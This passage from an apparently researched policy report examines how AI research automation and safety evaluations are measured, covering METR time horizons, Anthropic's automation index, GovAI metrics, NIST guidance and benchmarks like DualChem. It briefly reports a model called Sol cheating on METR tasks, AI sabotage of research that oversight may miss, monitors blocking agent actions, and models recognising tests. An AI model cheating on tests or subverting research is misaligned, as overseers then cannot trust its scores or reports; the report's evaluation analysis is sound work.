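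Counting cheating as success avoids that error but makes a larger one in the other direction. The model gets credit for a week of programming when it may only have found a bug in a test, which can be much easier. The argument for this rule is that breaking out of the intended task is itself a skill, and a worrying one. But that is a reason to measure the skill separately, because readers can't tell from a horizon of 270 hours whether the model is good at programming or at cheating.

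Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model with a long horizon. The exclusion would have been neutral if Sol had cheated at random. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

In ten runs on tasks of the same length, a model might solve two honestly, fail three and cheat on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the cheating runs are dropped, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore below this length under the first two rules and above it under the third. Because the curve of success against task length has a shallow slope, differences in success rate produce large differences in the horizon. With Opus 4.5's slope, doubling the odds of success at every length, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%, more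 than triples the horizon.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't provide an estimate of Sol's time horizon.

For such cases, the most useful convention may be to publish two estimates, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success, along with the share of runs in which the model cheated. If testers catch all the cheating, the model's honest ability should lie between the two estimates, much as the unknown applicants in New York's audits set lower and upper bounds on the selection rate. Readers who see a wide gap would at least know not to quote a single number. No convention can account for cheating that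 testers miss, because all three rules count it as success.

### One model on two harnesses

The harness, the software around a model during a test, can matter as much as the scoring rule. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that results can depend on the harness, which makes it difficult to compare different set-ups. For example, a model might score 60% on the standard harness an evaluator uses for every developer's models, but 95% on a harness with its developer's own features for managing context, the material the model has in view as it works.

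The developer would probably advertise the 95%, while the evaluator would use the 60% to compare models. Both choices are defensible. If customers can get the extra features, 95% is closer to what the product can do for them. A safety evaluator should want to know that figure too, because testing with a weak harness can miss a dangerous ability. But a rival that scored 70% on the standard harness would have done better than the first model under equal conditions, and a headline comparing its 70% with the first model's 95% would make the rival look worse.

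A developer could also improve a model's score after release by rewriting the harness without changing the model. Test results therefore need to include the name and version of both the model and the harness, and comparisons need to use the same harness. For time horizons, METR believes that the prompts in the harness also influence how often the model cheats.

### How much code AI writes

Time horizons and benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test. To measure how much AI research they have actually automated, several companies started with code. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

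Anthropic may have been well ahead, but the figures come from different months in a fast-moving year, and "new code" may not mean the same as "merged code". Suppose AI drafts 1,000 lines in one week. Engineers discard 600 and merge the other 400 along with 100 lines they wrote themselves.

| Calculation rule | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| All lines written that week | 1,000 of 1,100 (91%) |
| Merged lines | 400 of 500 (80%) |
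| Merged lines, if engineers rewrote half of the AI's and those count as human | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Anthropic's own figures illustrate how hard it can be to attribute code to AI or to people. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the typical engineer's total daily output in 2024. It would be odd for people to write more code by hand after handing most of the writing to Claude. Claude's true share may be well above 80%, or the count may credit people with some code that AI helped to write. The typical engineer may also differ from the average across the whole codebase.

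Even a perfect count of lines would be a poor measure of research. A model can raise its share by writing three lines where one would do, and a person may still write the few lines that matter most. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate from this increase that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

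### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as programming. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as a prototype that Anthropic built by examining internal work records, including messages on Slack. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy. These are the levels that matter for Anthropic's results:

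| Level | Meaning | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys the solution without people | None |

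The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. A moderate change in ability can produce a rise this steep, because a task doesn't count toward the 26% until it crosses the line between "large parts" and "most". If many tasks were just below that line in February, a slightly better model could have moved them all across it.

The headline figure also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a company has 90 tasks that would each take a person an hour and 10 projects that would each take 30 hours, and AI leads 26 of the short tasks and none of the projects. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but less than 7% of the work in human hours. A second company with the same level of automation could report 7% if it weighted tasks by hours.

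A rising share also doesn't have to mean that AI has taken over work from people. If people lead 100 tasks and AI agents add 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 35 of 135, or 26%. Anthropic says that its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that wouldn't have happened otherwise, including more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. An index could distinguish added work from work taken over from people by also reporting how many hours people spend on the tasks they still lead.

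Anthropic's own models rated the tasks. If Claude actually led 20% of tasks and collaborated on 70%, but the rater put one in ten collaborative tasks a level too high, the reported share of tasks led by Claude would be 27%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges limits including the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Having outside experts rate a sample of the same tasks would show how large the error is.

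Anthropic argues that other developers could publish comparable measurements regularly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. Anthropic's call for others to join is welcome, but if each company used its own model to rate its own Slack messages, the results would be hard to compare even if they shared a name.

Some of the figures Anthropic published alongside the index need less interpretation. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. Its monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. Like any incident count, this rate would also fall if the monitor became more lenient.

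### Asking the staff

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put this figure at around 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

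People may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents put the increase in the value of their work from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, which METR suspects is because they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual gains.

Survey results can mislead because of how missing answers are counted. In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. If a survey goes to ten people, nine answer, and one of them says the model could do a researcher's job, the share is 11% of those who answered. Counting the missing answer as a no lowers the share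 to 10%, but it would be 20% if the tenth person had answered yes.

METR also criticised the sample for being too small, and one answer matters more in a small sample than in a survey of thousands. Its other objections were that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of later evidence such as its own tests of the model, but found that the report did not establish that it was.

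### How much faster research is going

The two definitions of AI research automation in the literature differ in whether they concern the share of work AI does or the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues define it as the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* defines it as any use of AI that accelerates AI research. An agent that takes over a researcher's work but does it no faster would count under Chan and colleagues' definition but not CSET's.

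METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns speed. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks:

acceleration = growth of the index per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In the same autumn, Anthropic's staff described themselves as 12 times as productive, Claude led about a quarter of the work, and the models improved about twice as fast as before. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, but a newspaper could report any of them as "how much AI is speeding up AI".

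The figure of 1.9 also depends on the calculation rule. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it adds unreleased models. The date that divides "before" from "since" can matter even more. In spring 2026, Anthropic analysed the trend up to Claude Mythos Preview. Growth was 1.9 times as fast after the release of Opus 4.5 as before it, but 4.3 times as fast when the dividing date was the release of Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview. A later dividing date makes the result depend more on one or two models.

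These choices matter for safety because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, the public may never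 see the inputs to such a metric, and someone with legal access would have to verify it.

### Fourteen metrics, four of them for governments

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, a research organisation, had proposed something along these lines in March 2026. Their paper sets out 14 metrics, which they want companies and outside researchers to start tracking with government support:

| Source of data | Metrics |
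|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; the same compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI's usefulness; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; share of AI's work with defects; incidents in which AI subverts research |
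| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; uses of compute; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

They are as interested in oversight as in speed. They argue that the oversight gap, the difference between how much human control AI research needs and how much it gets, is what ultimately matters. A company where AI writes all the code but people find nearly all its mistakes may be safer than one where AI writes half the code and nobody checks it.

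They suggest that governments consider collecting four of the metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. These are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the uses of compute, and compute's share of research spending. Confidentiality would address part of McCandlish's objection. A regulator with each company's figures could still compare companies, but a buyer who saw only the industry total could not.

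The spending share has the simplest formula:

capital share = spending on compute ÷ total spending on AI research and development

A company that spends $700 million on compute and $300 million on everything else has a capital share of 70%. That share could rise because machines are replacing researchers, or just because the company has started a larger training run. If the price of compute halved, the share would fall to 54% with no change in how work is divided between people and machines. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together.

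Some of these metrics could be used to correct each other. Suppose a company records 10 incidents in which AI tried to subvert its research, and its oversight systems catch 40% of deliberate sabotage in experiments. The real number of incidents is then about 25. This estimate would be less misleading than the raw count, which leaves out undetected incidents, but it is accurate only if the systems catch real sabotage at the same rate as in the experiments. They may not, because an AI that follows an instruction to sabotage a project may be easier to catch than one that does so unprompted.

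### What a standard could fix now

The figures from ordinary company records are the closest to being ready. Accountants already separate spending on computing from spending on staff, and a government could define the capital share and the number of researchers in a few pages. It would have to decide, for example, whether to value company-owned compute at its purchase price or its rental value. The definitions would be reliable, but neither number alone is a good measure of automation. Dividing compute between safety and other research is harder, because companies would first need a common way to classify each computing job.

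The share of code written by AI could also be defined exactly within months, as a percentage of merged lines, with a rule for counting edited lines. Governments should hesitate to require this metric, because companies could raise or lower it by changing how verbosely AI writes, and because it provides little information about research.

The reporting of time horizons is ready to be standardised, but their measurement is not. Every published horizon could include the success level, the slope, the interval, the version of the task set, the harness and the treatment of cheating. A legal threshold such as "40 hours at 50% success" would be a mistake for now, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure the strongest models and the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on how testers treat cheating.

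The automation index, the acceleration factor and the count of subversion incidents are still at the research stage. Chan and colleagues say that "subversion incident" still needs a definition. The automation index could advance fastest because its levels already have written definitions. Anthropic, OpenAI and an outside evaluator could each rate the same few hundred task records, with company secrets removed, and publish how often they agreed on the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If they mostly agreed, a common index would be worth drafting. Otherwise, the scale would need sharper definitions before anyone compared two companies' percentages.

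## Standardising the method of testing: NIST and the international network

Governments can agree on how evaluators should design, run and report a test even where no measure is ready to become an official formula, as with time horizons and Anthropic's automation index. Evaluators then choose the measure themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union have both taken this approach. Their guidance is voluntary. Because it prescribes no metric, it is unlikely to lock in a weak one, but two developers can follow it closely and still publish numbers that nobody can compare.

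### The three stages of NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft numbered NIST AI 800-2 and invited comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers tests of language models and AI agents in which software scores the answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the practices in each of its three stages:

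| Stage | Main practices |
|---|---|
| Defining objectives and selecting benchmarks | State what the evaluation is for, then choose benchmarks that suit that purpose |
| Implementing and running evaluations | Design the protocol (prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring), track the results and look for bugs |
| Analysing and reporting results | Calculate the uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify the claims |

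A company testing how well a model can hack must first decide whether to measure its typical performance or its best. The best may matter more, since an attacker needs only one success. When the company designs the protocol, CAISI's design principles can conflict. Comparability favours giving every model the same prompt, while performance optimisation favours tuning the prompt to each model. External validity favours testing models the way real users use them, and cost control limits all of these. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, so that no agent can win by using more computing power.

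In its report, the company would state the uncertainty in its results, consider publishing the result for each question, and claim no more than the test supports. For example, a score of 40% on a set of hacking puzzles doesn't show that a model could break into 40% of company networks.

A company that followed all this would disclose the choices that can change a failure rate from 1% to 10% on the same answers, but CAISI doesn't say which choices to make.

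NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. In August it released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments customised to their needs, so two companies could both apply it correctly and have no measurement in common.

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

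NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), covers the statistics of AI evaluation. It distinguishes two things that people call a model's accuracy: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions like them.

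Take a model that always solves 50 of 100 questions and never solves the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no margin of error, because running the test again would give the same result. But the 100 questions are only a sample of the questions someone could have written, and another 100 might have included 45 or 57 that the model can solve. The scores (fifty 1s and fifty 0s) have a standard deviation of 0.5, so

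standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of questions) = 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05

The 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, so the model's generalised accuracy is 50% give or take about 10 points.

Many evaluators use this formula whichever accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report* explains that it gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. To get both right, an evaluator has to separate two sources of variation. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, W the average variance between runs on the same question, n the number of questions and K the number of runs per question. Then

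margin on the fixed set = 1.96 × √(W ÷ (n × K))

margin on similar questions = 1.96 × √(B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × K))

Compare the model above with one that has a 50% chance on every question:

| Model | Runs per question | Margin on these 100 questions | Margin on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 50, never solves 50 | 1 | None | ±10 points |
| Always solves 50, never solves 50 | 25 | None | ±10 points |
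| 50% chance on every question | 1 | ±10 points | ±10 points |
| 50% chance on every question | 25 | ±2 points | ±2 points |

Extra runs are a waste of money for the model that always solves the same 50 questions, because only new questions would narrow the margin. For the other model, extra runs narrow it considerably. An evaluator who runs each question only once can't tell which kind of model they are testing.

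Which kind of accuracy is used can also decide whether one model counts as better than another. Suppose a second model always solves 56 of the 100 questions. It is certainly better on this set. If it solves the same 50 as the first model plus 6 more, its lead on similar questions is 6 points, give or take about 5, so it is probably better there too. But if it solves 31 that the first model can't and fails 25 that the first model can, its lead is 6 points, give or take about 15, so it may not be better there. Readers can calculate these margins only if both developers publish their results for each question.

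Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model assumes

log-odds of a correct answer = the AI model's ability − the question's difficulty

and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Results from many AI models help to establish how hard each question is, which makes the estimate for each AI model more precise.

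The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, usually including that question difficulties follow a bell curve. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest would fit that assumption badly. Safety tests can show a similar pattern when a model refuses nearly every harmful request but answers a few of them every time. Evaluators should check that the assumptions fit the data before they trust the narrower interval.

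Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST shows, the mixed model gave about the same accuracies as simpler methods, but with the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy. It also revealed patterns that an average hides. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their results varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than on the argument task. An evaluator with money to spare should therefore write more table questions and rerun the argument questions.

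None of these three benchmarks tests safety, although the same arithmetic would apply to a refusal rate. Generalising to "similar questions" is a bigger problem for safety, because attackers don't draw their requests at random from the population that the benchmark represents. A narrow interval for the refusal rate on crude requests therefore gives no information about the rate on subtle ones.

### An agent that succeeds 70% of the time

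The Princeton researchers wanted CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In the draft, evaluators choose the number of runs by weighing cost against uncertainty.

Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, each completing 70% of 100 tasks on average. One completes the same 70 tasks every time, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first agent completes 70 tasks all five times, while the second does so for only about 17 (0.7^5 = 0.168). The first agent's owner can avoid giving it the 30 tasks it fails, but the second agent's owner can't predict which tasks will go wrong.

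Researchers at Princeton University call this property reliability, meaning how dependably an agent behaves rather than how repeatable a measurement is. They divide it into consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded instruction, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe its failures are). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 metrics. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. They describe the findings as preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks.

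Their objection is strong for agents, whose mistakes can do serious damage. Two agents may each fail 10% of tasks, one by returning a file in the wrong format and the other by deleting a database. But if NIST adopted all 12 metrics, it would be closer to prescribing the measure than the method. A smaller step would be to require several runs and a report of each result. Readers could then calculate consistency using whichever definition they preferred.

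### The network's best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators, building on 800-2. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They completed the document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

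To keep results comparable, the network recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. The network also recommends checking the grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This sample should include answers from every model being compared, because the same grader's error rates can differ between models.

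The network's most specific advice is about tuning. An evaluator who tries 30 prompts and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability, since some prompts will have done well by luck. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that could leave 25 for the final score, with a margin of error of about 20 points for a model scoring near 50%. On a benchmark of 1,000, it could leave 250, which would reduce the margin to about 6 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

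Evaluators should also keep full logs, record whether safeguards were on, and report any output suggesting that the model recognised the test.

The document's scope is narrow. It mainly covers capability tests on existing benchmarks and leaves out much of what people want to know about safety:

| Left out | Question that remains |
|---|---|
| Safeguard and red-team tests, including automated refusal tests | How easily can someone get prohibited output? |
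| Propensity evaluations | How likely is the model to deceive or break rules? |
| Agent evaluations | What will it do over a long task with real tools? |
| Human uplift studies | How much does it help a person do something harmful? |
| Interpretation of results | Is this score dangerous? |

Refusal rates, attack success rates and rates of covert action are therefore out of scope. An evaluator could use the document to measure a model's knowledge of viruses, but not to test whether the model would share that knowledge with a terrorist. The document also wouldn't settle whether a result of 40% is alarming or reassuring.

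The network has reasons for starting small. It expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests, says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers evaluators to 800-2 and other guides for the rest. Its members plan to give agents particular attention next. But the omissions are also consistent with a change of emphasis. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes took its present name, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a refocusing on long-term priorities. Buyers should not take a claim that a test followed the network's best practice as evidence that the model is safe.

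UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members agreed in early 2026 that reporting templates are useful, but did not agree on how flexible they should be. A loose template could let evaluators omit details that readers need to compare two tests.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

Careful statistics can't fix a benchmark whose answers are in the training data. Suppose a model could solve half the questions in a 600-question benchmark without having seen the answers, but it has memorised leaked answers to 120 of them. It gets those 120 right and half of the other 480, so it scores 60% instead of 50%.

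One defence is a canary string, a unique piece of text included in the benchmark's files. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on those files. Keeping the questions secret is safer, because a model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on a website that copied the questions without it.

NIST began doing this in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data the models have not seen. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises common data, metrics and scoring, so here it fixes the measure as well as the method. But the first tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the public safety task tests video analysis, not whether the AI is safe. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports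 that the programme will expand in four phases. NIST has warned against using the early results to predict how models will perform in all real-world applications.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, is much closer to a safety test. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which had just become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a compound, and Scale has kept the data from developers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models. Their accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on the 67% score is about 4 percentage points.

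A score of 67% doesn't show how safe a model is, because the same correct answer can help a drug researcher or a poisoner. More worryingly, Scale's researchers found that models didn't refuse more often when they judged the risk to be high and the benefit low, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. DualChem also doesn't directly measure how much a novice could achieve with a model's help, which would require a study comparing people with and without the model.

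Secrecy protects the test from developers, but it also hides mistakes from outsiders. The Princeton researchers found that errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had made agents look overconfident when they were right. Outsiders would struggle to find out if DualChem had similar errors, or if its experts had rated an ordinary industrial process as highly dangerous. Outside checks would also be valuable because Scale sells testing infrastructure and hopes to build more benchmarks for the government.

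ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. UK AISI describes the Canadian institute's position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold dangerous details such as data on chemical weapons. For a benchmark like DualChem, Scale could publish a few harmless sample questions and let independent chemists confidentially check a random 100 of the 600 answers. If they found five errors, readers would know to give little weight to a 3-point gap between two models.

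Test questions become less useful over time, even if they are never leaked. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about models. Models' recent gains were mostly in the difficult tasks that might matter for real-world risk. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing harder questions, and can retire and publish old ones that are harmless.

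### When developers still choose what to measure

The sharpest criticism of 800-2 came from 18 civil rights and other advocacy groups. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026) says that the most consequential decisions come in the first stage, when someone decides what to measure. NFHA had applied the draft to language models that recommend houses, to see whether they would steer buyers by race. It concluded that even a well-executed evaluation can miss the harms that matter most if nobody designed it to look for them.

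The groups want discrimination tests to be mandatory for AI in areas that civil rights law covers, such as housing, lending and employment. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it could name discrimination as something that evaluators should normally test. NIST would then face the choices New York faced with hiring software. A chatbot that recommends houses has no selection rate, so someone would have to decide whether to compare the prices, the schools or the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods it suggests to different buyers.

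Developers' current habits support the groups' point. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of 56 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of 11 models between April 2025 and March 2026. Seven announcements included MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only three included BBQ, a test of social bias, and one included WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Developers may have reported other safety tests that weren't among the 56. But even if developers had followed 800-2 perfectly for all 11 models, a reader could have compared only three of them on BBQ and none on WMDP.

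Shared methods help most when developers use the same questions but calculate the result differently. Suppose two developers send the same 1,000 harmful prompts to their models, and the same judge sorts the answers. Developer A counts partial compliance as a failure and developer B doesn't:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 10 | 20 |
| Partial compliance | 40 | 60 |
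| Refusals | 950 | 920 |
| Published failure rate | 5% | 2% |
| Failure rate, full compliance only | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate, full or partial compliance | 5% | 8% |

A is safer than B under either rule, although the published rates make B look safer. Anyone with the verdict for each prompt can see this, and with the transcripts they could also use a different judge. Publishing results question by question therefore provides much of the benefit of a common calculation rule without everyone having to agree on one. However, CAISI only suggests that evaluators consider publishing this way, and the network recommends keeping logs but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

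If B had used its own 1,000 prompts, readers could see from the logs why the rates weren't comparable, but they couldn't make them comparable by recalculating. Someone would have to choose one set of prompts for both, which a large customer could do for its own suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, agreed to work with CAISI on evaluation guidelines and checklists that agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Agencies could compare the models on offer if a checklist specified the benchmark, the version and the scoring rule. A checklist that required only an evaluation in line with 800-2 would give them carefully documented results that might all measure different things.

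## Who would set the definitions and how they would be revised

NIST and the international network leave the choice of measure to evaluators, so a common safety metric would need someone else to choose the prompts, the judge and the formula. The candidates are legislators and regulators, European standards bodies, government technical institutes, and an authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to run themselves. Each lacks something that a rule-maker needs. Roughly, they compare like this:

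| Rule-maker | Legal force | Expertise | Access to models | Independence from developers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Binding | Low | Whatever the law demands | High, despite lobbying | Years |
| Regulators | Binding within their powers | Varies | A legal right in the EU, planned in Australia | High, despite lobbying | Months to years |
| European standards bodies | Voluntary, with a legal benefit | High, much of it from industry | None of their own | Mixed | Years |
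| Technical institutes | None | High | Voluntary agreements | High, but developers can end the access | Months |
| Planned industry authority | None so far | Very high | Potentially the best | Low | Unknown |

### Legislators and regulators

California may set the definitions itself. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had already told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent verification organisations and one that creates a register of AI auditors and provides for standards of independence and integrity for them. The baseline standards are still only a recommendation.

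Ziosi and colleagues (2026) favor a more gradual approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to resolve this dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies check the claims, and the evidence informs later rules.

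Under this approach, if every company picks its own prompts and denominators, California could have plenty of evidence about each company after years of disclosures but little basis for choosing one measure for all of them. The state could reduce this problem with little effort by requiring companies to disclose the counts behind every rate they publish, which wouldn't commit anyone to a formula.

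By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability" because an agency can only report to the legislature. The group wants a federal law to let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Ziosi and colleagues also expect California to need stronger rules later, so much of the disagreement is about whether an agency should be able to write them without going back to the legislature.

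Few people have the relevant expertise, so it is hard to keep rule-makers separate from developers. After working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI and another writer to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't discredit the report, but any official body will recruit from the same small group.

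Australia plans to have a new regulator enforce the rules and the Australian AI Safety Institute supply the technical expertise. According to Piper Alderman, the proposed duties for companies include allowing independent evaluation and responding to updated standards as technologies change. Under the second duty, a metric could change without a new act of parliament. But the government hasn't published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds that would decide which companies the law would cover.

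A regulator also needs access to the models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and test it. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a state programme that has more than 80 scientists and access to a $500 million computing partnership but can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists could define attack success rate well and still be unable to calculate it for an unreleased model.

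The White House has kept the metrics in its voluntary testing framework secret. This may make it harder for developers to train a model for the test, although those that take part will presumably learn something about it. The secrecy hurts everyone else more, because buyers can't compare results without knowing the formula and outsiders can't tell whether the government changed it between models.

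### European standards under the AI Act

The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of European standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. A metric in such a standard would have nearly the force of law, although no parliament had voted on it.

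Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical diagnosis, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Developers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics they used, but the Act doesn't specify any metrics. Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology (measurement science) authorities.

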